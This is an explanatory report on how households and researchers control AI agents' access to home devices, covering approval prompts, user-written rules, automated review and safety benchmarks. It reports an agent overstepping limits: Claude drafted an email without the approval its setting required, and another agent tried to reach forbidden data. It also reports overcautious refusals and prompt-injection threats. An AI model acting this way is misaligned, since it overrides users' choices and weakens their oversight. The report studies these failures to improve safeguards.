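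Even dividing access by function may be too coarse. Locking and unlocking a car use the same mechanism, but almost nobody would mind if an agent locked a car they had left open. Google makes this distinction for door locks, where its block applies to unlocking. The same distinction would suit a car. An owner might let an agent lock the doors, close the windows and stop the heater at any time, but unlock the doors, open the windows and start the heater only on request.

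### When the agent's own app asks

The platform determines what an agent can reach, but the app often determines whether the agent asks first. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products in May and June 2026. Two were chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode. The other three were Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, which work on a person's computer, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine.

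For each product, Michael and Roesner created a new account, explored its settings and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder of files. They gave the agent tasks it should have been able to complete, repeated them under every available setting, and then withdrew the permissions to see whether the agent lost access. They did not connect any home devices or cars. They also could not see the products' internal workings, although the browser's log showed which tool calls Claude made.

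ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval for every action that a permission covered, and apparently offered no way to turn the prompts off or approve anything in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and ChatGPT used that browser to open Gmail, which had required permission in chat mode. A user could therefore bypass all the prompts, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing agent mode.

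Codex prompted the user for approval by default but offered the option of having a model review requests instead. Once a user turned on this automated review, it applied to every tool in the session. A household with the same setup would be unable to let a model approve changes to the lights while keeping a user prompt for the alarm.

Claude had "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" settings for each tool. It created an email draft without asking even with "Needs approval" selected, and the log showed that the app had marked the call as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent this behaviour only by removing Claude's access to the tool.

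The draft was a problem because the user had chosen a setting under which the app was supposed to ask first. An unwanted draft does little harm, and the inference was not absurd, since the testers had asked for an email. But if an app made the same inference from "get the house ready", it could turn down the heating while the parent still expected to be asked. The Gmail result is a reason not to rely completely on the statement in Home Assistant's guide that Claude asks first, though Michael and Roesner did not test that connection, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since.

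Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents push people towards one of two extremes: answering frequent prompts, which risks consent fatigue, or leaving the decision to a model whose reasons they cannot see and whose settings they can barely adjust. Even with an accurate model, the parent could not predict which of Friday's steps would trigger a prompt.

The automated checks could also be stricter than the user wanted. When the testers asked ChatGPT to send an email that imitated a prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. Erring this way is safer than being too permissive, but again the user had no setting that would make the agent follow their instruction.

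### What researchers have proposed instead

The same paper surveys 21 systems that researchers and developers proposed between 2024 and 2026. All of them let permissions differ between users. Michael and Roesner contrast this with rules that a company applies to everyone, such as one that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is wrong for someone who books through a specialist travel agency or someone who never wants to share a passport number. Google's block on unlocking doors also applies to every user.

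Michael and Roesner began with 30 proposals and dropped nine that did not concern agents, did not allow for individual users or did not describe a concrete system. Eight of the remaining 21 had passed peer review, and most of the rest were preprints. They then classified each system by how the user states a rule, how the software turns the rule into a form it can apply (derivation), and how it catches violations while the agent is working (enforcement).

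The first of these varies most. One system, AC4A, offers two methods and so counts twice below.

| How the user states a rule | Systems | What the parent in the running example might do |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot state one | 5 | Nothing; the software predicts the rules from the request |
| Ordinary language | 6 | Type "keep the house warm if anyone is in" |
| Security labels | 3 | Mark the request as private |
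| A choice from fixed options | 5 | Pick "always", "once" or "never" for the heating |
| Structured rules | 2 | Specify a device, a range and a time |
| Anything, including code | 1 | Write a small program |

Permission methods that give users more control also require more work from them. A fixed option such as "always" takes a second to choose but cannot express a condition such as "unless someone is upstairs". Users can state that condition in ordinary language, but the software then has to interpret what they meant.

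Systems differ in how they derive an agent's access rules. In nine systems, the software applies exactly what the user specified. In four, a model translates the user's statement into rules, and in seven, a model predicts the rules from the request, past choices or other context. Prediction can fail when a user preparing for a trip asks the agent to "get the house and car ready". If the model makes the same mistake as the agent and infers that the task requires an unlocked car, the resulting rule will let the agent unlock it.

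Twelve systems enforce access limits with checks that do not depend on a model's judgement. Three of these rely partly on asking the user, which Michael and Roesner count as deterministic because the software then does what the user decided. They do not count a system as deterministic if a model writes the checking program, because the model can make mistakes and an attacker may be able to influence it through prompt injection.

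Of the 21 proposals, twelve try to spare the user effort, eleven base their rules on formal methods, which give each rule a precise mathematical meaning, and twelve enforce rules deterministically. Michael and Roesner write that no system fully achieves all three aims. However, their lists include FORGE, a system that translates ordinary language into formal rules, under all three, which makes the gap look slightly smaller. Commercial products are much further from achieving these aims. Their one clear advantage is that most let people change permissions later, which only six of the proposals clearly do.

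Most of the proposals also assume a single user and an honest provider. When they name a danger, it is usually that the agent misunderstands something or is manipulated by prompt injection. Only GuardAgent considers malicious users in a system that several people share, and only GAAP protects data from the agent's provider. Homes need both protections more than office software does, since a family shares its thermostat and the thermostat's records show when everyone is out.

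### Three rules for the trip

To enforce rules deterministically, a program has to stand between the agent and the devices, where it can pass on each tool call, refuse it or ask the user. The same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result. For the trip, the parent could set these rules:

1. Let the agent set the heating to anything from 17 to 21 degrees. Allow 14 to 17 degrees only if the motion sensors have detected nobody for half an hour. Otherwise ask, and leave the heating alone if nobody answers.
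2. Ask before arming the alarm. If nobody answers within ten minutes, leave it off.
3. Let the agent warm the car between 6:30 and 7:30 on Friday. Never let it unlock the car.

The program refuses everything else. Security engineers call this failing closed, and it matters because a list of rules will always leave something out.

At 6:40 the agent sends a command to warm the car. The function and time match the third rule, so the program passes the command on. At 6:45 the agent sends a command to unlock the doors, and the program blocks it. The agent's guess about luggage makes no difference because the program does not evaluate reasons. Prompt injection fails here in the same way. A planted calendar invitation could make the agent send the unlock command repeatedly, but the program would block it each time.

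The heating is harder because the agent scheduled it on Thursday evening to drop to 14 degrees the next morning. The program has to check the rule when the change takes effect. If it checked only when the agent created the schedule, it would test whether the house was empty about twelve hours too early. Suppose the change comes due at 7:05, a few minutes after the sensors detected the whole family. The program prompts the parent, who is now driving and does not answer, so the heating stays on, which happens to be the right result.

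But suppose the agent tries again at 7:40. The daughter has gone back to bed, no sensor has detected anyone for half an hour, and the program lets the temperature fall, so she wakes up in a cold house. Deterministic enforcement guarantees that the program follows the rule, but the rule relies on a motion sensor, which does not reliably distinguish a sleeping person from an empty house. The parent could fix this by requiring a person to confirm that the house is empty, though this would add another prompt.

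The alarm rule also has a drawback. When the agent asks at 7:20 and the parent does not reply, the alarm stays off. This spares the daughter a false call-out, but if she had gone on the trip after all, the house would be empty and unprotected until someone noticed the message. The parent has to decide in advance which mistake is worse, and the answer may well be different on a weekend when everyone is away.

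These rules work only if the agent has no other route to the devices. If the agent holds the Tesla token, it can send the unlock command straight to Tesla. The checking program therefore has to hold the token, and the agent must reach the car only through that program. This would also make up for Tesla's broad permission, because the program could refuse commands that Tesla would accept.

The agent could also reach a forbidden result through a different command. A household may already have a "leaving home" routine that turns down the heating and arms the alarm. If the program checks only for the command that arms the alarm, a request to run the routine will not match the second rule. The program would still block the request because it refuses anything that matches no other rule. But a parent who later found this inconvenient and allowed all routines would unknowingly let the agent arm the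 alarm.

Few parents will write conditions like these by hand. They are more likely to type "don't leave the car open" and have a model translate it into a rule, which might cover the doors but not the boot. The program would then enforce the faulty rule as strictly as a correct one. Parents would catch some of these errors if they were shown the finished rule in plain words, and they would have to read it only once.

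The checking program can also have faults. None of the 21 systems has a mathematical proof that its enforcement works as intended. Michael and Roesner think a proof would be worth the effort because the enforcement code is a small part of any agent. Even without one, a household with only three rules can still test each rule. The parent could stand beside the locked car, tell the agent to unlock it, and see whether the doors stay locked.

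## Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions

Two of the three rules for the trip can end in a question to the parent, so they protect the household only if the parent answers sensibly. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how people answer such questions on phones, and they have recently begun to study how people answer them from AI agents. The experiments with agents involve office work, travel and programming, and none involves operating a lock or an oven.

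### Phone permissions and security warnings

Android phones once showed people a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they could accept the list or cancel the installation. To learn whether users noticed, understood and acted on these lists, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*, 2012). Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a conference presentation that 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions during installation and 42% did not know that permissions existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they looked at permissions.

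People may ignore such a list and still care about what it allows. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), 36 people used phones that recorded each time an app used a permission, and were then interviewed. At least 80% of them would have blocked at least one request, and the group as a whole considered more than a third of the requests invasive. Like the parent, they had agreed to something general at the start and objected to particular uses later.

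Asking for consent at each use would give people a chance to object, but it also causes consent fatigue. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which users heeded permission warnings substantially less often over time. The decline was much slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) puts the benefit of such changes at 20%. A new colour or layout can make someone look at a prompt again, but it adds no information about the action.

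### Three permission designs compared

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) compares the main ways of controlling an agent by testing them on people who do not work in software. The 113 participants, all US residents, each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, calendar entries and an airport trip. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach.

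Yan assigned each participant one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval** (34 people). The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). A model had decided in advance which actions could run and which needed the participant's approval. It let 8 run and referred 10, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Standing rules** (35 people). The participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

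| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

People who wrote their own standing rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which meant about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person in one day. The adjusted gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the required actions under every design, so the differences in overreach did not come from people refusing everything.

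The 53.9% for automated review reflects the participants' decisions more than the model's. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who could have refused every one but approved 46%. A model that missed some overreach would have let those actions run without asking the participants.

Approval also depended heavily on the action. When people had to approve each action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. About a third accepted each of the other actions: travel insurance, a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

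### Why standing rules blocked less

Participants could have used their rules to settle decisions in advance, but they set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants reviewed 199 of the 245 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved about 90% of the overreach actions that were carried out.

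They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Part of that gap may come from selection, because someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and would then not be asked. But selection cannot explain the weaker protection overall, because the 133 approvals were still 54% of all 245 overreach actions, including those that "never" rules had blocked.

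Yan's experiment does not show why people became more permissive. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risky cases. They did not notice the difference. Participants reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable differences in their ratings, so a household's feeling that it controls its agent is weak evidence that it does.

The categories were also too broad for many people to make one decision about each. Before the simulated day, each participant said how the assistant should handle two examples from each category. In 66 of the 140 pairs, the two answers differed, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule. Someone who wants the assistant to pay necessary fees but never buy optional extras cannot express that with one rule about spending. Home devices may allow clearer divisions, such as separate rules for heating and locks.

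In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an example, then set its category to "ask", and later received a prompt for the matching overreach action. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. Yan cannot tell whether they had reconsidered or just clicked without thinking. Either way, "ask" was a weaker safeguard than "never".

Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but their effect on time was unclear. The adjusted saving over per-action approval was 13 seconds, and the confidence interval ran from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for setting the rules. People set the rules only once, so the saving should grow over weeks of use.

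The experiment's main limitations are that participants followed a script for about 11 minutes, with no real money, messages or devices, and that nothing bad happened to them if they approved too much. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the people recruited before that, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the later recruitment does not explain the result. However, only 16 of those people had used standing rules.

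### Sorting tools into categories

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan categorized every action by hand. A working product would have to do this automatically for tools written by many companies, so Yan also built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the server offers a tool, a language model labels what the tool can do, based on its name, description and expected inputs. Ordinary code then applies the user's rules to those labels.

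Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, and three people independently labelled 120 of them, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these to improve the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It matched the human labels exactly for 69% of the tools and got the main action right for 90%. Simpler methods did worse. For example, searching a tool's name or description for words such as "delete" matched the labels exactly for 43% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

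Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence labels to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the model had assigned high confidence to most of its wrong labels. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

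Another weakness, which home devices would expose, is that the program labels a tool once and does not look at the details of each command. A single tool that both locks and unlocks a car would get one label, so the household would have to allow both actions or block both.

### Reusing a decision within limits

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a system that checks the inputs. It describes each tool call by where the information comes from, where it goes, whether the information is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, changing or deleting. When no rule covers a call, the user chooses how far to extend the approval, perhaps to one file or to everything in its folder. ConLeash then allows later calls that stay within that boundary on all four points and prompts the user again when a call crosses it.

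In a home, an agent might ask to set the bedroom to 19 degrees. The user could approve only this change or any bedroom temperature from 17 to 21 degrees, instead of choosing between "allow" and "always allow". If the user approved the range, the agent could set the bedroom to 20 degrees the next evening without asking, but it would need to ask before setting it to 14 degrees or changing the temperature in another room.

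Sixteen people tried ConLeash in May 2026 or earlier, in sessions of about an hour. Each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons, using recordings of agents working on files, emails and calendars. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls automatically because an earlier decision covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

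People were therefore more willing to grant lasting permission when it had clear limits, which is encouraging after Yan's result. But Li and colleagues do not report how often participants refused calls that crossed a boundary, which is where protection failed in Yan's experiment. The study also had few participants, more than half of whom used AI agents every day, and a researcher was on the video call throughout.

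The participants also wrote prohibitions in their own words, such as never sending a tax document to anyone, and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. It failed when people were vague, as with "don't touch my photos".

ConLeash leaves the final decision to deterministic enforcement, but a language model first has to describe each tool call in terms of the four points. Li and colleagues tested this on 50 work sessions recorded by six developers. The sessions contained 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. ConLeash's language cannot yet express time limits, even one as simple as "allow for today", so the parent could not use it to let the agent warm the car only between 6:30 and 7:30 on Friday.

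### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt usually describes one action, but the danger may come from how that action combines with earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices. A home agent could combine physical actions in a similar way. Starting a petrol car remotely is safe on a driveway, and closing a garage door is usually safe, but doing both with the car inside can fill the garage with carbon monoxide.

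Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about office tasks, half of them unsafe. They gave four groups of 20 different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
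| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the sentence about consequences seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 points and could plausibly have been zero. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. They also took twice as long as with the short description and rated the task as considerably more demanding.

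In the running example, a better prompt might read, "Arm the alarm at 7:15? Nobody has confirmed that everyone has left." The parent would probably then think of the daughter. This prompt takes longer to read than "Arm the alarm?", so a household is unlikely to want one like it for every light. It also works only if the system identifies the missing confirmation as important.

### Approval rates in everyday use

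The largest body of real approval decisions comes from people using programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To judge how attentive users are, researchers also need to know how many dangerous requests users catch.

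Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a normal approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated review blocked 89% of the same commands.

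Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The participants were also working on someone else's code and had little to lose. Still, the experiment was much larger than the others, and participants did not know that it was measuring their response to a dangerous prompt. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. If this change covers connected home platforms, Claude may change the heating without asking, even in households that expect it to ask first.

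The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those plans were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the rate doesn't measure how much danger people notice. But it suggests that people engage more with one proposal they can understand than with a stream of small commands. For the trip, the agent could show the parent all its planned steps on Thursday evening, including the unlocked car at 6:45. Nobody has tested whether households would catch more mistakes this way, and a plan approved on Thursday could still be wrong by Friday.

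Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that the way users reviewed the agents' actions had contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The collection contains only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how risky either practice is.

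Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle these prompts. Of the 107 people who answered this part of the October 2026 survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstate their care. They are also professionals who can often understand the command they are asked to approve, while most households could not understand a technical request to a car.

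About three-quarters of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. That preference makes sense for program code but is a poor guide for a home, where viewing the bedroom camera needs only read access yet is more intrusive than switching on a lamp.

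After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a parent who refuses to let the agent unlock the car doors for the luggage probably does not want it to open the boot instead.

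They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. This matters for software that predicts permission choices partly from earlier ones, like the system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025). If a parent approves forty heating changes without reading them, the software could treat all forty as changes the parent wanted.

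### A home agent that proposes 40 actions a day

Suppose a home agent proposes 40 actions a day, and the household wants 38 of them while the other 2 are overreach. Yan's results suggest roughly what each design would do.

With per-action approval, the household answers all 40 prompts. Participants in Yan's study approved 40.3% of overreaching actions under this design. At that rate, an average of about 0.8 of the 2 unwanted actions would run each day.

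In Yan's experiment, automated review referred 3 of the 11 required actions and all of the overreach to people for approval. At the same rates, the household would get 10.4 prompts a day about wanted actions and 2 about overreach. People approved 46.1% of the overreach, so the household would approve about 0.9 overreaching actions a day.

Standing rules referred 182 of 385 required actions and 199 of 245 overreach actions for approval, which would mean 18.0 prompts a day for required actions and 1.6 for overreach. In total, 60.4% of the overreach actions went ahead, either automatically or after approval, which is equivalent to 1.2 a day.

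| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 40 | 12.4 | 19.6 |
| Time spent answering them | 5.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Overreach that runs each day | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Overreach that runs in 30 days | 24 | 28 | 36 |

The times are based on the average time per prompt in Yan's experiment, which was about 8 seconds with per-action approval, 12 with automated review and 9 with standing rules. On these figures, per-action approval compares poorly with automated review, because the household would answer about 240 extra prompts for each additional overreach action it stopped. But this comparison assumes that the model refers all overreach, as it did in Yan's script. If the model missed one action in ten, overreach under automated review would rise to just over 1 a day.

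The estimate for per-action approval is probably too optimistic as well. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day but only 5% in this example, and people have less reason to stay alert when questionable requests are rare. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones. If the household caught overreach at the testers' rate of only 13.6%, about 1.7 unwanted actions would run each day, or 52 a month.

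The kind of overreach matters just as much. Per-action approval would let through 1.8 actions a day if people judged both daily actions like the call to the airport, but 0.4 if they judged both like the public post about travelling. Nobody has measured whether people treat an unrequested change to the oven more like the call or the post. They might be more careful because of the physical danger, or less careful because the appliance is familiar.

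The prompts would also be harder to judge. "Buy a $25 lounge pass" contains most of what a person needs to decide, but whether to approve "Heat the oven to 200 degrees" depends on whether somebody has left a plastic tray inside. The person who gets the prompt may be at work, and the person in the kitchen may not get one.

Yan's participants sat at a screen with nothing else to do, so they answered every prompt. People in a household would leave some unanswered. If the system treats silence as a refusal, it will stop more overreach than these figures suggest, but it will also block some actions the household needs. It will stop less overreach than the figures suggest if it treats silence as approval.

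Yan's four categories (spending, messages, deletion and private data) do not cover physical devices. Under the rules of the experiment, a command to heat the oven would have run automatically, whatever the participant had chosen. A home product would need separate categories for heat, locks and vehicles, and people might well choose "never" more often for those than they did for spending or email.

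A count of overreach actions also does not measure how serious each one is. Twenty-four unwanted changes to the hall lights in a month would be irritating, but leaving the oven on once in an empty house could burn the house down.

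## Tests of whether software can judge when to act, ask or refuse

A household that relies on automated review needs a model that refers the right actions to a person, as the model in Yan's experiment did. Researchers test this judgement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases whose correct answers they chose in advance. Every model gets the same cases, and the researchers count each kind of mistake. The results don't show how often an agent would make mistakes in a real home, because real requests don't arrive in the proportions the researchers chose, and the right answer may depend on a fact that no test case contains, such as a daughter being asleep upstairs.

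### Clear requests and vague ones

*SMH-Bench*, which the appliance maker Midea built with several universities, tests agents in simulated homes. The simulator tracks the state of every device, so a program can check what the agent changed. The 1,100 tasks are set in homes ranging from small flats to a house with 135 devices. The benchmark's makers tested 13 models on it.

In 150 of the tasks, the request is vague. The user may complain ("The room is too dark"), describe a situation ("I am going to rest for a while") or leave out a detail. If the user says "Use the oven to heat up my lunch", the agent should ask how long to heat it, then start the oven once the user answers.

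Each model worked in two ways. In one, it read a full description of the home and gave a single answer. In the other, it started with a list of rooms and devices, looked up whatever else it needed and acted step by step, as a real agent would.

| Model | Simple commands, step by step | Vague requests, single answer | Vague requests, step by step | Automations, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
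| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 72.7% | 92.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 61.3% | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.3% | 65.3% | 85.3% | 64.0% |

Twelve of the 13 models handled vague requests better when they could look things up. The models were weakest on automations, which are instructions that run later, either at a set time or in response to a sensor reading. The agent in the running example used automations to schedule the heating and the alarm.

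The single-answer test results for four models also include counts of needless questions and premature actions. GPT-5.4 asked 60 times when it should have acted, and acted 25 times when it should have asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often acted too soon, with 14 needless questions and 46 premature actions. Gemini's errors were almost evenly split, at 33 and 32. A household choosing between these models might care more about which error a model tends to make than about the few points between their overall scores.

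The tests were harder in larger homes. DeepSeek-V3.2, working step by step, correctly handled 98.7% of the vague requests in the smallest homes and 63.3% in the largest. This is a concern for enthusiasts, who have the most devices and are probably among the first to connect an agent.

The scores depend on what the benchmark counts as correct. For "The room is too dark", the expected result is two lights at 80% brightness and a fully open curtain, which would annoy someone who wanted only a reading lamp on. GPT-5 wrote the tasks and judged the agents' clarifying questions, although human reviewers agreed with 98% of its verdicts in a sample of 200. The benchmark also counts an error with a lock the same as an error with a lamp. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

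A higher score would not necessarily have helped the family. The agent had incomplete information about who was going, but "Get the house and car ready for tomorrow's trip" has no obvious gap like the missing cooking time. An agent could pass every vague-request task and still find nothing to ask about.

### Telling a command from everything else in the room

An agent with cameras and microphones must first decide whether anyone has given it a command. *PromptShield Home* uses 19 short scenarios that researchers acted out and recorded. Two are still images that test whether a model can tell an empty room from an occupied one. In the other 17, the system sees a scene and a proposed action, such as switching off a light or triggering an emergency alert, and must carry out the action, block it or ask the user.

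Only three of the 17 scripted scenes call for action. Two contain a command clearly addressed to the agent, and the third shows a real fall. In the rest, people talk to each other, a television plays, words appear on a screen, or someone holds a yoga pose that looks like a fall. The researchers compared AI models with simple detectors that react to a wake word, a body position or text on a screen. They worked out each detector's response from the scripts, without running the detectors.

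| System | Unwanted actions carried out (of 14) | Needed actions carried out (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Model that sees video | 0 | 0 |
| The same model with a transcript of the sound | 4 | 0 |
| Model that sees and hears | 1 | 0 |
| Third model choosing between the decisions of the other two | 1 | 1 |
| A program that always refuses | 0 | 0 |

The program that always refuses is right in 14 of 17 cases (82.4%), compared with 13 for the video model, but it would be useless in a home. The researchers therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

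Every model configuration missed the real fall. The model with sound asked the user about the alert rather than blocking it, but someone lying injured on the floor may be unable to answer. It asked the user in 16 of the 17 scenes, and these questions were not a sign of careful judgement. When the researchers ran a version of this model five times, its decision changed between runs in 16 of the 17 scenes.

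The researchers suggest using a motion or radar sensor to detect possible falls and a video model to filter out false alarms. With the models they tested, the filter would also have dismissed the one real fall. A system that always followed whichever of the detectors and the video model was right would get 16 of the 17 cases, but nobody has built one.

Seventeen scenes are too few for precise rates. Only three actions were needed, so each one changes the rate for needed actions by 33 percentage points. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones may do better. The experiment is more useful for showing that a model can look cautious by doing almost nothing.

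### Faults and harmful requests

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested six models on 250 requests that each involved several devices, from a category that mixes instructions the home can carry out with ones it cannot. The best model scored 89.9% on F1, a measure that falls when a model leaves out a correct command or adds a wrong one.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez then wrote cases about faults, with help from a language model, and tested agents and models on 25 of them. These included power cuts, failed updates, automations that had stopped halfway and conflicting sensor readings. Scores fell to between 33.2% and 48.6%. They conclude that agents working step by step cope better with faults than models that answer once, but the differences are small and the margins of error are up to 10 points either way.

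Neither test covered when the agent should have asked someone. But conflicting sensor readings could plausibly lead an agent to turn off the heating while someone is upstairs, and a model that handles such conflicts badly is unreliable at determining whether the house is empty.

The same researchers connected an agent to a working Home Assistant installation with no critical devices, and gave it a temporary token and a limited set of tools. They then asked it for information from a part of the system it was not allowed to reach. The agent tried to get the information instead of declining, but deterministic enforcement stopped it, because none of its tools could reach that part of the system.

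Software should refuse some requests even when the user means them. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 kinds of software, including a smart home. The smart-home requests include disabling carbon monoxide detectors and using leftover access to harass a former partner. The researchers placed each request at the start of a conversation or after up to 20 ordinary tasks.

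All seven models tested behaved more safely later in the conversation. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, acted safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 57.8% when it came after 20 ordinary tasks. The strongest, a version of Gemma 4, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. These figures combine all 16 kinds of software and cover only openly available models, so they don't give a separate rate for homes or for the best commercial agents.

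Sun and colleagues show that an agent's safety score can depend on what it did before receiving a harmful request. They point out that existing tests present the harmful request first. Many home requests may also arrive at the start of a conversation, if people speak to the agent a few times a day and each exchange starts a new one. The researchers recommend having the agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before anyone uses it, which on average hardly affected how well the models used their tools. Even after 20 tasks, the best model still complied with about one harmful request in twelve.

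### Predicting what a user would allow

A model can also try to predict what a particular user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a system that does this for personal data. In an online study, 205 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with which tools, in eight areas of life including the smart home. A language model predicts a person's new decisions using their earlier ones and details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program makes predictions based on people who have made similar choices, and passes the most confident ones to the language model.

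The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It made two kinds of error:

- **False grants.** It allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.
- **False denials.** It refused 14.8% of the requests that people had allowed.

When the researchers kept only the software's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

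A program that always chose to share would have been right about 69% of the time in this test, compared with the system's 85.1%. The system was right only 66.9% of the time for a user whose earlier decisions it had not seen, and 77.7% of the time when it had seen decisions from one to four earlier tasks. A household would therefore get the worst predictions in its first days with an agent, when it also has the least experience of what the agent does.

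Accuracy was lowest for the smart home, at 80.1%, mainly because the system refused 23.8% of the requests that people would have allowed. The only smart-home tool in the study controlled lighting. The study covers sharing data rather than operating devices, so it has no evidence about locks, cameras or ovens.

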